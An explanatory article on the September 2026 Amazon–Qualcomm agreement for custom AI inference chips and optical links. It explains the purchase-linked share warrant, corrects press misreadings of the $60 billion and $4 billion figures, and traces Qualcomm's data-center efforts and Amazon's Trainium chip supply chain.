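# Amazon and Qualcomm's AI chip agreement of September 2026

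## What was agreed, and the terms needed to follow it

On 8 September 2026 the American chip company Qualcomm announced that it would work with Amazon on several generations of custom chips for Amazon's data centers. The chips are for inference, which means running trained AI models. The two companies will also develop optical links to carry data inside Amazon's networks. Five days earlier Qualcomm had issued an Amazon subsidiary a warrant, which is a right to buy up to 25 million Qualcomm shares at $161.26 each until September 2036. The warrant vests, or becomes usable, in parts. It vests in full only if Amazon's payments to Qualcomm reach $60 billion, which is more than Amazon has ordered.

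### The press release and the filing

In its press release, Qualcomm (2026) called the arrangement a "multi-generation collaboration" on "customized silicon at scale" for AI inference. The arrangement also covers optical connectivity at speeds up to 1.6 terabits per second (1.6T) and beyond, using two Qualcomm technologies. The first, SerDes, is a circuit that merges the parallel streams of data inside a chip into a single stream (Deutscher, 2026, *Qualcomm inks AI chip, optical networking deal with Amazon*). The second, the optical DSP, is a processor that corrects signals sent over fiber. Qualcomm also plans to do more of its own chip-design work on Amazon's computers, including through Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI models.

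The release does not mention the warrant or give any product names, quantities, delivery dates or prices. The financial terms are all in a Form 8-K, the report that a US-listed company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to disclose events that shareholders should know about. TMTPost's Chinese-language summary of that filing, *高通将向亚马逊发行至多2500万股股票的认股权证*, lists payments for server chips, technology, systems and manufacturing services as counting toward the $60 billion. Qualcomm's law firm, Sidley (2026), describes the vesting conditions in similar terms, as "certain commercial arrangements, purchase orders, and actual purchases by Amazon."

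The $60 billion is the upper limit of the purchases tied to Amazon's warrant, and the research firm Futurum calls it a ceiling rather than a floor in *Qualcomm Lands $60 Billion Custom Silicon and 1.6T Optics Deal with AWS* (2026). Much of the early coverage described it as an order. Lilly (2026), in *Qualcomm Strikes Major Amazon AWS Deal For Custom AI Data Center Chips*, wrote that Amazon "commits up to $60 billion in hardware purchases through 2036". A Reuters story on KSL, *Qualcomm strikes AI chip deal with Amazon*, said Amazon received its right to the shares "in exchange for $60 billion in business". If Amazon spent $10 billion and then stopped, it would keep whatever part of the warrant had vested and forgo the rest. None of the terms that TMTPost lists would oblige it to spend the other $50 billion. Amazon did make an initial purchase commitment, and according to TMTPost, 3.75 million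 of the 25 million shares vested on the day of issue because of it. TMTPost's summary gives no dollar amount for that commitment.

Some coverage also misinterpreted the figure of $4 billion. The Next Web's *Qualcomm hands Amazon $4B of warrants to build custom silicon for AWS* (2026) gives it as the value of the warrants, and Hale's *Qualcomm signs $4 billion "multi-generational" data center and AI deal with AWS* (2026) gives it as the value of the whole deal. The figure is the total exercise price, 25 million shares at $161.26 each, or $4.03 billion. Amazon would pay Qualcomm that amount for the shares, or give up shares worth that amount if it chose the cashless exercise that the filing also allows. Amazon's gain would be the difference between the exercise price and the market price on the day. If Qualcomm traded at $200, Amazon would gain $38.74 a share, or about $969 million on the full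 25 million. At $161.26 or less, it would gain nothing by exercising the warrant. An unexercised warrant still has some value because the share price may rise before 2036, but there is no reason for that value to equal $4 billion.

The Next Web makes a better-supported claim in the body of its article, where it writes that "Amazon is being paid in equity to become a customer." The size of the payment depends on how much Amazon buys and on Qualcomm's future share price.

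### How a warrant differs from a share

A warrant only gives its holder the right to buy shares later at a fixed price, called the exercise price. A shareholder already owns part of the company, usually with a vote and a claim on any dividends. Amazon's warrant carries no votes or other shareholder rights, so Amazon did not become a part-owner of Qualcomm on 3 September. An analyst quoted in Fierce Network's *Qualcomm pivots toward data centers with Amazon custom-silicon deal* (2026) said "Amazon does not take equity in a vendor it plans to test-drive", but Amazon has no equity from this warrant until it exercises some of it.

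Before Amazon owns any of these shares, a portion of the warrant must vest, which depends on Amazon's dealings with Qualcomm, and Amazon must then decide to exercise it, which depends mostly on the share price. The stock options that investors trade among themselves are normally rights over existing shares, whereas a company typically creates new shares when a holder exercises a warrant, which slightly reduces everyone else's portion. Qualcomm's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the SEC, lists 1,070 million shares in early November, so another 25 million would add about 2.3 percent.

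### The two companies

Qualcomm, founded in California in 1985, makes most of its money from mobile phones. It sells chips, mainly the processors and modems inside smartphones, and licenses patents. The newsletter writer yogesh002 explains that any company that makes a cellular device owes Qualcomm a royalty, typically a percentage of the selling price, even if the device uses a competitor's chip. For the quarter to June 2026, Qualcomm (2026) reported chip revenue of $8.5 billion, including $5.1 billion from handsets, and licensing revenue of $1.3 billion. Its subsidiary Qualcomm Technologies runs the chip business and is Amazon's supplier under the agreement. The parent company issued the warrant because the warrant is for the parent's shares.

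Qualcomm's revenue for the fiscal year that ended on 27 September 2026 fell 3 percent to $43.1 billion because of a slump in smartphones, according to Telecompaper's *Qualcomm Q4 revenues fall 8% as shift away from smartphones takes time*. Reuters noted in September that Qualcomm will eventually lose Apple as a modem customer. The Amazon agreement could matter a good deal to a company of this size. If Amazon spent the whole $60 billion evenly over ten years, Qualcomm would receive $6 billion a year, or about 14 percent of its fiscal 2026 revenue.

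The part of Amazon that concerns Qualcomm is Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, storage and AI models from its own data centers. AWS is a hyperscaler, one of a handful of companies, including Microsoft, Google and Meta, that run data centers on the largest scale. It is an unusual customer for a chip company because it designs chips itself, through a subsidiary called Annapurna Labs, whose products include the Graviton general-purpose processors and the Trainium AI chips. It also buys from several of Qualcomm's competitors. What Amazon wants from Qualcomm therefore depends on which parts of the work it would rather not do itself.

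### How a data-center chip comes about

Engineers first decide on a chip's architecture, which includes the tasks it should be good at, how many computing units it has, how much memory sits near them and how the chip connects to its neighbors. Circuit designers then write the logic in a specialized programming language, and software turns this into a layout of transistors and wires, billions of them in a large chip. Almost no team designs a whole chip from scratch. For standard jobs, such as moving data on and off the chip, teams license ready-made blocks from other companies, called "IP" (for intellectual property), and focus on the parts meant to make their chip better than others. They also spend a lot of time simulating the design, because mistakes soon become very expensive to fix.

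They become expensive at tape-out, when the team sends the finished layout to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The foundry produces a set of masks, which work like stencils for printing each layer of the circuit, and prints many copies of the chip side by side on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For an advanced chip this takes months. A packaging plant then cuts up the wafer and mounts each chip on a base that carries power and data to it. For many AI chips, stacks of memory are also added to the package at this stage. Chips are tested before and after packaging. If engineers find a serious flaw in the first samples, they have to correct the layout, pay for new masks and wait for another batch.

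At the end of July, Qualcomm's management told investors that wafer production had begun on two custom chips and that both would bring in revenue in the December quarter (*Q3FY26 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). Both designs were therefore past tape-out more than a month before the Amazon announcement. Qualcomm did not name the two customers. Futurum infers that AWS is one of them; the dates fit but don't prove it.

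Neither Qualcomm nor Amazon owns a foundry, so both depend on outside factories for the wafers. They can negotiate who handles the steps before and after that. A hyperscaler with a strong design team can settle the architecture and write the logic itself, and pay a partner for licensed blocks, for the physical layout and for managing the foundry, packaging and tests. Or it can give a supplier a list of requirements and buy finished chips. Futurum thinks the announcement is compatible with Qualcomm either supplying design services and blocks for a chip whose architecture stays with AWS, or adapting its own technology to AWS's specifications. Its article carries a notice that AI tools helped to produce it and that the firm has worked for companies it covers. The two arrangements would involve very different sums, since a supplier of complete chips is paid for the whole product. The filing does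 not show which one applies, because "technology" and "manufacturing services" count toward the $60 billion alongside server chips.

### Custom and merchant chips

Custom silicon is the industry's term for chips made for one customer. A merchant chip is one its maker designs at its own expense and sells to anyone, as Nvidia does with its AI processors. A custom chip can leave out features its buyer doesn't need, and the buyer avoids paying a merchant supplier's profit margin on every unit. But the buyer has to cover the whole design cost. If the design and masks cost $500 million, for example, that adds $5,000 to each chip in a run of 100,000 but only $250 to each in a run of two million. This is why the buyers of custom AI chips are mostly hyperscalers, which order enough chips to spread the cost.

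The same arithmetic applies to each generation of chips in the "multi-generation" agreement described in the press release. Each is a new design with its own tape-out and costs, and the customer can normally reconsider before paying for the next one. An agreement that covers several generations makes repeat business more likely, and the warrant gives Amazon a further reason to stay, but sales of chips that nobody has designed yet are far from certain.

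### Training, inference and the two stages of an answer

Training produces an AI model by running it over enormous amounts of data and adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the results are good enough. Inference is the use of the trained model, whose weights stay fixed. A developer pays for a training run once, but the cost of inference grows with every question users ask, so a chip that makes inference even slightly cheaper can save a large operator a lot of money.

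Inference in a language model has two stages, which put different demands on a chip. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During prefill, it reads the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can work on many at once, and its speed depends mainly on how much arithmetic it can do per second. During decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. For every new token, the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory again, along with the stored results of its work on the text so far. It does relatively little arithmetic with this data, so its speed is limited by how fast the memory can deliver it.

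Memory speed tightly limits how fast a chip can generate text for one user. As a rough example, a model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. If the model uses all its weights for every token, the chip must read all 70 gigabytes each time. At 3.5 terabytes per second, each reading takes a fiftieth of a second, so a single user gets at most 50 tokens per second, however many computing units the chip has. Operators get around this in part by serving many users with each reading of the weights, though every extra user also adds stored text to fetch.

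Prefill and decode differ so much that an operator can use separate chips for them. Futurum reports that AWS already does this in Bedrock, where it has paired its own Trainium chips for prefill with Cerebras chips for decode. Futurum sees an opportunity there for Qualcomm's High Bandwidth Compute (HBC), a design that joins computing circuits directly to stacks of memory. In the September announcement, Qualcomm mentioned only "AI inference", not HBC or decode.

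## How Qualcomm entered the data-center market, 2017 to August 2026

When Amazon signed the agreement, Qualcomm had almost no record as a supplier to data centers. It had tried to become one in 2017 but gave up within about a year.

### Centriq, the Cloud AI 100 and Nuvia

In November 2017 Qualcomm began selling the Centriq 2400, a central processing unit (CPU) for servers. A CPU is the general-purpose processor that runs a computer's operating system and ordinary programs. Intel made nearly all server CPUs at the time. Centriq had up to 48 cores, each running its own stream of instructions, and used the instruction set of the British company Arm, as phone processors do. Qualcomm priced the top model at $1,995 and claimed more than four times the performance per dollar of Intel's most expensive server chip. But most server software existed only in versions for Intel's instruction set, so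 buyers had to convert and retest their programs before they could save any money.

Two days before Qualcomm launched its server chip, the rival chip company Broadcom made an unsolicited offer for the whole of Qualcomm. To persuade its shareholders to reject the offer, Qualcomm promised them $1 billion a year in cost cuts. The US government blocked the takeover in March 2018, but Qualcomm went ahead with the cuts, and by the end of that year it had closed almost all of its server business. Hyperscalers have reason to remember this, because a company that designs servers around a supplier's chip needs the supplier to keep making successors.

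Qualcomm announced its next data-center product, the Cloud AI 100, in April 2019. It was an inference accelerator, a chip that does the arithmetic of running AI models while a CPU runs the rest of the server. In November 2023, almost three years before the 2026 agreement, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, began renting out servers that used the chip. These servers, called DL2q instances, each had eight Cloud AI 100 cards with 16 gigabytes of memory per card, so a 70-gigabyte language model would have needed at least five cards.

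The business stayed small. As late as June 2026, at Qualcomm's investor day, the head of its data-center division, Tony Pialis, introduced the Saudi company Humain as its first data-center customer. In Qualcomm's (2026) transcript of the event, chief executive Cristiano Amon describes a more modest purpose for the Cloud AI 100, learning how to mature the company's software. He said new models could now run on Qualcomm's accelerators within 24 hours. His account may flatter a product that sold slowly, but the software problem was real, because developers write most AI models with Nvidia's chips in mind and a competitor has to supply the programs that translate them for its own hardware.

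In January 2021 Qualcomm agreed to pay $1.4 billion for Nuvia, a start-up that three former Apple engineers had founded to design server CPUs. Qualcomm had them design laptop chips instead. Amon told investors that the first aim was to compete with Apple's M-series laptop chips, and that versions for phones and cars followed. The laptop chips went on sale in mid-2024 with cores that Qualcomm calls Oryon. Qualcomm now plans to use Oryon cores in a server CPU in 2028.

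### The AI200, Humain and Alphawave

Qualcomm returned to the data center in October 2025, when it announced two inference accelerators, the AI200 for 2026 and the AI250 for 2027. It would sell them as cards or complete racks. An AI200 card has 768 gigabytes of the low-power memory used in phones, 48 times as much as a card in Amazon's DL2q servers. The AI250 will be the first product with HBC, Qualcomm's combination of computing circuits and stacked memory.

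The first buyer was Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. It planned to install Qualcomm accelerators drawing up to 200 megawatts of electricity, starting in 2026. Neither company gave a price for the order. At Qualcomm's figure of 160 kilowatts per rack, 200 megawatts would power up to about 1,250 racks. Amon had expected data-center revenue to build up in fiscal 2028, but thought Humain would probably bring that forward to fiscal 2027, which began on 28 September 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Qualcomm CEO Amon*. By the end of August 2026, Qualcomm had announced that Adobe had moved AI workloads onto the Humain platform.

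Meanwhile, Qualcomm bought Alphawave Semi, a British company that designed and licensed the circuits that carry data between chips, for about $2.4 billion. The companies announced the deal in June 2025 and completed it in December. Pialis, Alphawave's founder and chief executive, took over Qualcomm's data-center division. Alphawave also brought customers. Amon said in June 2026 that Alphawave had been licensing designs to companies developing custom chips, and that talks with them sped up once Qualcomm owned it, because Qualcomm had the factory capacity and supply chain to commit to large volumes.

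### Apple's departure and the memory shortage

Qualcomm was making these investments while its phone business shrank. From autumn 2020 it had supplied the modem, the chip that connects a phone to the cellular network, for every new iPhone. Apple had bought Intel's modem business in 2019 and released the first iPhone with its own modem in February 2025. On the earnings call of 29 April 2026, Qualcomm's chief financial officer, Akash Palkhiwala, still expected to supply 20 percent of the iPhones due that autumn and none after that (LSEG's *Q2 2026 Qualcomm Inc Earnings Call* (2026)). Three months later he said the share would be "materially lower" and that revenue from Apple would fall by about half between the September and December quarters.

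Palkhiwala had said that growth of more than 60 percent outside handsets in fiscal 2027 would replace all of the previous year's product revenue from Apple. On the July call, Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon calculated that 60 percent came to about $7.5 billion, and Palkhiwala accepted that as a fair estimate, according to LSEG's *Q3 2026 Qualcomm Inc Earnings Call* (2026). That is about 17 percent of Qualcomm's fiscal 2026 revenue. For fiscal 2027, Qualcomm expected less than the roughly $2 billion from Apple it had previously indicated, so it was about to lose more than $5 billion a year. Palkhiwala did not expect Apple's patent royalties, a separate business, to change before the two companies renegotiate their license.

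Rasgon also asked whether Qualcomm was deliberately starving Apple of chips to use the silicon elsewhere. Palkhiwala rejected that description but said supply constraints had played a part.

The other problem was the price of memory, which rose sharply because AI data centers were buying so much of it. Phone makers, Chinese brands in particular, built fewer phones and sold from stock, so they ordered fewer processors. Qualcomm's handset revenue fell from $6 billion in the March 2026 quarter to $5.1 billion in the June quarter, compared with about $6.3 billion a year earlier. Amon and Palkhiwala said in both April and July that Chinese orders would reach their low point in June. In the September quarter, total handset revenue was still down 26 percent from a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Qualcomm Handset Revenue Falls 26% in Fiscal Fourth Quarter* (2026).

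Spending on AI data centers was hurting Qualcomm's phone business, but it was also the most obvious potential source of new revenue. Combined revenue from cars and connected devices grew 28 percent in the June quarter, but from a base of only $3.4 billion a quarter.

### The first custom-silicon customers

Until spring 2026, Qualcomm's public plans for AI mostly involved merchant products such as the AI200. On the April call, Amon announced that the company was also making a custom chip for "a leading hyperscaler", with the first shipments due in the December quarter. He called it a multi-generation engagement but would not say whether the chip was a CPU, an accelerator or a networking part. Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked whether Qualcomm had changed its strategy from merchant to custom chips, where margins tend to be lower. Amon said the company would do both because, as a newcomer,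 it had to be flexible.

Timothy Arcuri of UBS asked whether the chip was an existing Alphawave project. Qualcomm had owned Alphawave for only four months, and he thought a chip with much of Qualcomm's own technology could hardly be ready by the end of the year. Amon said that talks with data-center customers had probably begun before the purchase, and deferred further details until June. Pialis then told investors that Qualcomm's custom wins included older Alphawave projects that were now going into production, as well as two large hyperscaler deals won in the previous six months. Arcuri's point about timing still applies to those two deals, because a design first ordered in early 2026 would not normally be in production by July. Either Alphawave or the customer must already have done much of the work.

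In May, reports appeared that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, would buy millions of custom Qualcomm chips for its data centers. Qualcomm's shares rose 11.6 percent in a day on the news, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *While Nvidia Battles AMD, Qualcomm Quietly Signed the Biggest AI Deal* (2026). The chips were for inference, including for ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, and MarketBeat treated the order as separate from the one Amon had announced in April. Both articles are commentary for investors, and neither gives contract terms. Qualcomm did not name ByteDance at its investor day or on its July call. But when an analyst asked in July whether US restrictions on China threatened the data-center business, Amon replied that they did not restrict Qualcomm's existing engagements, and compared Qualcomm with other companies "providing solutions for China". His answer strongly suggests that Qualcomm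 had a Chinese data-center customer.

### The investor day of 24 June 2026

Qualcomm presented its full plan in New York on 24 June, under the brand name Dragonfly. The plan had four product lines, which would start earning money one after another. The dates below come from Palkhiwala's and Pialis's presentations and from that day's press release (Qualcomm, 2026).

| Product line | What Qualcomm plans to sell | Timing |
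|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Chips for copper and optical links, mostly from Alphawave | Revenue already in fiscal 2026 |
| Custom silicon | Chips for individual hyperscalers | Revenue from the December 2026 quarter |
| AI accelerators | AI200, then AI250 and AI300 with HBC | Revenue from the second half of fiscal 2027; AI250 samples in mid-2027, AI300 samples in 2028 |
| CPUs | C1000, with more than 250 Oryon cores | Revenue from the second half of fiscal 2028 |

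Samples are early units that customers test before deciding on large orders, so any large sales would come after the sampling dates. Qualcomm had announced the AI200 accelerator for 2026, but Palkhiwala did not expect accelerators to contribute revenue before about April 2027. Most of the first year's data-center revenue would therefore have to come from custom silicon.

Palkhiwala set a target of $5 billion in data-center revenue for fiscal 2027 and $15 billion for fiscal 2029. In late 2024, Qualcomm had aimed for $22 billion from everything other than handsets in fiscal 2029, all of it from cars and connected devices. The new target for the same year was $40 billion, and data centers made up $15 billion of the $18 billion increase. Palkhiwala also wanted Qualcomm to have, within five to seven years, more than 5 percent of a market the company put at $1 trillion, or over $50 billion a year.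 Fortune (2026) reported that Qualcomm's shares rose as much as 15 percent that day but had lost most of the gain by Friday, amid a wider fall in technology stocks.

Qualcomm expected most of the $5 billion to come from two hyperscalers, each buying at least $1 billion of custom chips in the year. The rest would come from connectivity, Humain and the first accelerators. James Schneider of Goldman Sachs asked whether Qualcomm already had orders for the full amount. Palkhiwala said only that the company had "high confidence" in its forecast. Amon said later in the session that Qualcomm had secured wafers and memory for all $5 billion. Securing that supply was necessary in a year of shortages and shows that Qualcomm expected the orders, but a supplier can reserve capacity before any customer has committed to buy.

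The $15 billion target is much less certain. Asked whether existing customers were enough to reach it, Palkhiwala cited talks with a variety of them across several products and generations. Pialis added that "a few gigawatts" of complete systems would be enough. On Qualcomm's schedule, fiscal 2029 is the first full year with all four product lines on sale, so the target depends on a CPU and accelerators that no customer had yet been able to test.

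### Meta, Microsoft and Modular

Meta was the only hyperscaler to announce a supply agreement at the event. The agreement covers several generations of CPUs, and Meta chose the C1000 for its next generation of servers. Qualcomm (2026) said production would start in the second half of 2028 but gave no volumes or prices. Palkhiwala forecast CPU revenue in the second half of fiscal 2028, which ends in September 2028, so the first sales would have to come between July and September to meet that forecast.

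Pialis said Qualcomm returned to server CPUs after Centriq because of AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps. Between the model's steps, an agent runs searches, code and other ordinary software, much of it on CPUs, which Pialis said were already in short supply. Arm's instruction set is also far more common in data centers than it was in 2017. Qualcomm expects the C1000 to run at more than 5 gigahertz and to deliver more than twice the performance per watt of competing server CPUs. The performance-per-watt estimate compares a chip planned for 2028 with products on sale in 2026, and Intel, AMD and others will have released new ones by 2028.

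Microsoft promised less. Pialis introduced a video by its chief executive, Satya Nadella, as an account of how Microsoft would deploy HBC in its Azure cloud data centers. In it Nadella praises HBC and looks forward to "building on that together", but mentions no order, product or date. According to Constellation Research's *Qualcomm outlines new CPU, AI accelerator roadmap, inks deal with Meta*, Holger Mueller, an analyst who attended, described the arrangement as a co-design effort. When another analyst asked whether Microsoft and Humain were the two large customers in the 2027 forecast, Palkhiwala did not name them and counted Humain separately.

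Amazon also sent a video, in which Panos Panay, who runs its devices business, talked about Alexa and the consumer products that use Qualcomm's chips. He did not mention AWS or hint at the September agreement.

Qualcomm also announced on 24 June that it would buy Modular, a software company, and completed the purchase on 29 July. Modular's co-founder Chris Lattner had created the programming language Swift at Apple and worked on the software for Google's AI chips. Modular's software lets developers write an AI program once and run it on chips from different makers, including Nvidia and AMD, and Qualcomm said it would keep the software open to all of them. The software should help most with the merchant accelerators, because their buyers may have years of work invested in Nvidia's software, whereas a hyperscaler that orders a custom chip usually has its own programmers to write for it.

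### The July call and the link to Amazon

Qualcomm last described its data-center business before the Amazon announcement on 29 July. The two custom chips then in wafer production were for different customers, both of which Palkhiwala called "global scale hyperscalers". Qualcomm had purchase orders from each, and it expected revenue to start in the December quarter and rise through the year. Purchase orders are stronger evidence than a forecast, but Palkhiwala did not say how much of the $5 billion they covered.

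The rest of the plan was at an earlier stage. The first HBC chip had only just passed tape-out, and Amon expected to show working silicon "in the coming quarters". Other potential customers had told Qualcomm they wanted to see how its accelerators and CPUs performed before going ahead. Amon acknowledged that investors wanted more proof too.

Palkhiwala also became more pessimistic about the profit on custom chips. In June he expected their gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the product, to be slightly below the company's average. In July he called it "significantly lower" than the chip division's usual 48 to 50 percent, enough to lower the division's average by 1.5 to 2 percentage points. If data centers bring in about an eighth of the division's revenue in fiscal 2027, as the company's targets roughly imply, a reduction of that size means the gross margin on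 data-center sales would be around 33 to 37 percent. He had said in June that the business would still raise the company's operating margin, because custom chips need less spending on research and overheads per dollar of sales than Qualcomm's other products.

Amazon closely fits the description of one of the two customers. At a conference on 8 September, Palkhiwala said that revenue from Amazon would start in the December quarter and that Qualcomm was "already in production with them", Fierce Network reported. If Amazon were a third custom-silicon customer, Qualcomm would have had to sign it and begin production in the six weeks after the July call, which is very unlikely given how long a chip takes to design. The press reports and Amon's answer about China also suggest that ByteDance is one of the two, which would make Amazon the likely candidate for the other. If Amazon is one of the two,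 Qualcomm was already expecting at least $1 billion from it in fiscal 2027.

Alternatively, early sales to Amazon could consist partly or wholly of optical parts, which the agreement covers along with custom chips. In that case, neither of the July customers would have to be Amazon. Pialis had said in June that a leading hyperscaler had approved Qualcomm's connectivity products for use and that their revenue would grow over the next four quarters. Qualcomm did not connect Amazon with either of the July customers when it announced the agreement. NAND Research notes in *Qualcomm AWS Deal* that the dates match well with those of the hyperscaler Amon mentioned in April, but still considers it unclear whether the two are the same.

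## How Amazon designs and buys AI chips, 2015 to August 2026

When Amazon signed with Qualcomm, it had been designing chips for its own data centers for about ten years and was renting them out in very large numbers. It still paid other companies for much of the work of turning a design into a finished chip, and it also bought AI chips from some of its competitors.

### Annapurna Labs and its chips

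Most of Amazon's chip expertise comes from Annapurna Labs, a small Israeli company it bought in 2015 for a reported $350 million, according to BNN Bloomberg (2026). The two companies had begun working together around 2013, when Annapurna was secretly developing low-power networking and server chips, according to IEEE ComSoc's *AWS to deploy AI inference chips from Cerebras in its data centers*. Every AWS server now depends on Nitro, a family of chips that grew out of this early work and takes over networking, storage and security tasks from the server's CPU.

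Graviton, a CPU for ordinary computing, followed in 2018, the year Qualcomm closed its server business. It uses Arm's instruction set, as Qualcomm's Centriq did. Unlike Qualcomm, Amazon could install the chip in its own data centers and rent it out cheaply by the hour, so customers could test their software on it without buying a server. Schultz reports in *How Amazon became one of the world's top chip companies*, an article on Amazon's own website, that by 2026 Graviton supplied more than half of the processing power AWS was adding, and that 98 percent of the thousand largest customers of EC2, AWS's server-rental service, used it at least to some extent. Futurum therefore sees little room at AWS for Qualcomm's planned server CPU.

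Annapurna's first AI chip was Inferentia, which AWS launched in 2019 for inference. Trainium followed in 2020 for training, Fortune (2025) reports. Amazon now offers Trainium for both training and inference, and by April 2026 Trainium was running most of the inference in Bedrock. Any inference chip from Qualcomm would therefore have to do something better or more cheaply than Trainium already does.

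### Trainium3

AWS made the newest version, Trainium3, generally available on 2 December 2025. According to AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025), each chip can perform 2.52 quadrillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. It has 144 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory used in most large AI chips, and reads from it at 4.9 terabytes per second. A 70-gigabyte language model would fit on one chip, which could read all the model's weights 70 times a second.

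AWS links up to 144 Trainium3 chips into a system called an UltraServer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator*, a full UltraServer is as fast on 8-bit arithmetic as Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, which has 72 Blackwell Ultra processors. Each Trainium3 is only about half as fast as a Blackwell Ultra, so it makes economic sense only if it costs Amazon much less than an Nvidia processor.

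The chip took some months to reach large volumes. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said shipments had started at the beginning of 2026. TrendForce's *Alchip Says Key Customer's AI Chip Enters Mass Production in May* (2026) forecast that they would grow from the second quarter, and more visibly in the second half. Before then, most Trainium chips in use were older models. In the year to spring 2026, Amazon deployed more than 2.1 million AI chips from all makers, over half of them Trainium, according to Converge Digest's *Amazon Q1 2026* (2026).

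### Who does what on a Trainium chip

*AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025), an article in the chip supply chain newsletter SemiAnalysis, describes how Amazon divides up the work. Amazon has not published an equivalent account. Annapurna designs the chip's architecture and logic, and licenses the SerDes circuits from the American company Synopsys. Alchip, a Taiwanese design firm, turns the logic into a physical layout and designs the package. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes the chip on its 3-nanometer process, and the Korean company SK Hynix and the American company Micron supply the memory. Trainium2 used Samsung memory that ran at 5.7 gigabits per second per pin, compared with 9.6 for the memory in Trainium3.

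Amazon also buys the same chip in two ways. In one, Alchip owns a set of masks and buys the components from TSMC. In the other, which accounts for most of the volume, Annapurna owns a separate set of masks and deals with TSMC directly. Alchip does a similar amount of design work in both cases, but Patel and colleagues expect it to earn less revenue from the chips that Annapurna buys itself. Qualcomm would likewise earn less revenue for similar design work if Amazon bought the wafers itself.

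The next table combines AWS's specifications with the account by Patel and colleagues, whose figures for Trainium4 are forecasts. The Trainium4 date is based on Jassy's statement in April 2026 that the chip was about 18 months from broad availability.

| Chip | Broad availability | Memory | Memory speed | Physical design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 | December 2024 | 96 GB | About 2.9 TB/s | Marvell, with help from Alchip |
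| Trainium3 | December 2025 | 144 GB | 4.9 TB/s | Alchip |
| Trainium4 | About October 2027 | 288 GB | About 20 TB/s | Alchip in the lead, other firms involved |

Trainium4 will come in two versions, one that connects chips using the open standard UALink and one that uses Nvidia's NVLink. Alchip (2026) expects to finish the design of a 2-nanometer AI accelerator by the end of 2026. That would fit Trainium4's schedule, but Alchip does not name the customer.

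### Marvell, Alchip and the limits of a long agreement

Amazon's agreement with Marvell, an American maker of networking and custom chips, is its closest precedent for the Qualcomm deal and has all the same main elements. In December 2024 Marvell (2024) announced a five-year, "multi-generational" agreement to supply AWS with custom AI products, optical DSPs, Ethernet switch chips, optical modules for links between data centers, and chips that keep signals clean inside servers and along copper cables. Marvell planned to do more of its own chip design on AWS's computers, and Amazon received a warrant that depended on its purchases, according to Bloomberg's *Marvell's AI Momentum Bolstered by Design Wins, New Contracts* (2024).

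AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said at the time that a cost- and power-efficient cloud begins with leading-edge chips designed for its customers' needs. Marvell's data-center business dominated its results in mid-2025, largely because of its work on Amazon's Trainium and Trainium2 chips and Microsoft's Maia chips, according to The Next Platform's *Marvell Is Saved By The AI Boom, But Every Deal Is Tough* (2025). But people had already speculated for a year that Amazon was moving its Trainium work to Alchip.

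According to Patel and colleagues, Marvell competed with Alchip to design Trainium3 and lost, because Trainium2 had taken far too long. Marvell had also struggled with the interposer, the thin layer of wiring that connects the computing chip to its memory, and Alchip had to help produce one that worked. Cody Acree, an analyst at the investment bank Benchmark, also concluded in December 2025 that Marvell had lost both Trainium3 and Trainium4. Kawa's *Marvell sinks after Benchmark cuts company* reports that Harlan Sur of JPMorgan disagreed. He thought Marvell's purchase of the optical-chip company Celestial AI gave it technology that Amazon would need. Marvell's chief executive, Matt Murphy, said he had orders for his largest AI customer's next product. "We didn't lose any business," he told CNBC, as quoted in Tiger Newspress' *Marvell Technology Rebounds 2.5%* (2025).

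Later events support the view that Alchip won Trainium3. In May 2026, when TrendForce expected Trainium3 shipments to grow, a 3-nanometer AI accelerator that Alchip had worked on for a North American customer entered mass production. Murphy's statement could still be true. Acree thought Marvell's forecast could be based on further Trainium2 sales and work for Amazon's satellite network, and the five-year agreement covers many products besides AI chips.

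Alchip had earlier missed one generation of its largest customer's product, which was the main reason its revenue fell by about 40 percent in 2025, to $992 million, according to Quartr's *Alchip Technologies (3661) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026). Quartr does not name that customer, but the dates fit Amazon and Trainium2. If the SemiAnalysis account is right, Marvell's five-year agreement didn't guarantee it work on the next generation of Amazon's main AI chip. Qualcomm's investors have good reason to be cautious about the word "multi-generation".

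Amazon also buys finished products. Futurum lists Broadcom, which makes switch chips and optical DSPs, as an AWS supplier but gives no details of a contract. Nvidia is the largest outside supplier of AI chips that Amazon has discussed publicly. Converge Digest reports that Amazon was preparing to install more than a million Nvidia GPUs, the processors on which most AI models run, starting in 2026. Jassy told investors in April that most of the AI chips coming into Amazon's data centers were Trainium but that the company was still ordering "substantial quantities" from Nvidia (MarketBeat, *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026).

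### Anthropic and the other large customers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is Amazon's most important Trainium customer. Amazon is also an investor in the company. Schultz writes that Anthropic has committed to use up to five gigawatts of current and future Trainium chips, and that Claude runs on more than a million Trainium2 chips. Jassy valued Anthropic's latest agreement with AWS at over $100 billion. Patel and colleagues write that AWS put most of its Trainium2 chips into groups of 64 because Anthropic's models ran better in them than in groups of 16.

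OpenAI will use two gigawatts of Trainium capacity starting in 2027. In February 2026 it committed to spend $100 billion on AWS services over eight years, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Meta has agreed to use tens of millions of Graviton cores, mainly for the ordinary computing that AI agents need.

In April, Jassy said customers had committed to spend more than $225 billion on Trainium. The Anthropic and OpenAI agreements could account for most of that, although neither company has to spend its whole commitment on Trainium. Both companies have enough engineers to write software specifically for Amazon's chips, which many smaller customers can't afford to do.

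### Cost, revenue and shortages

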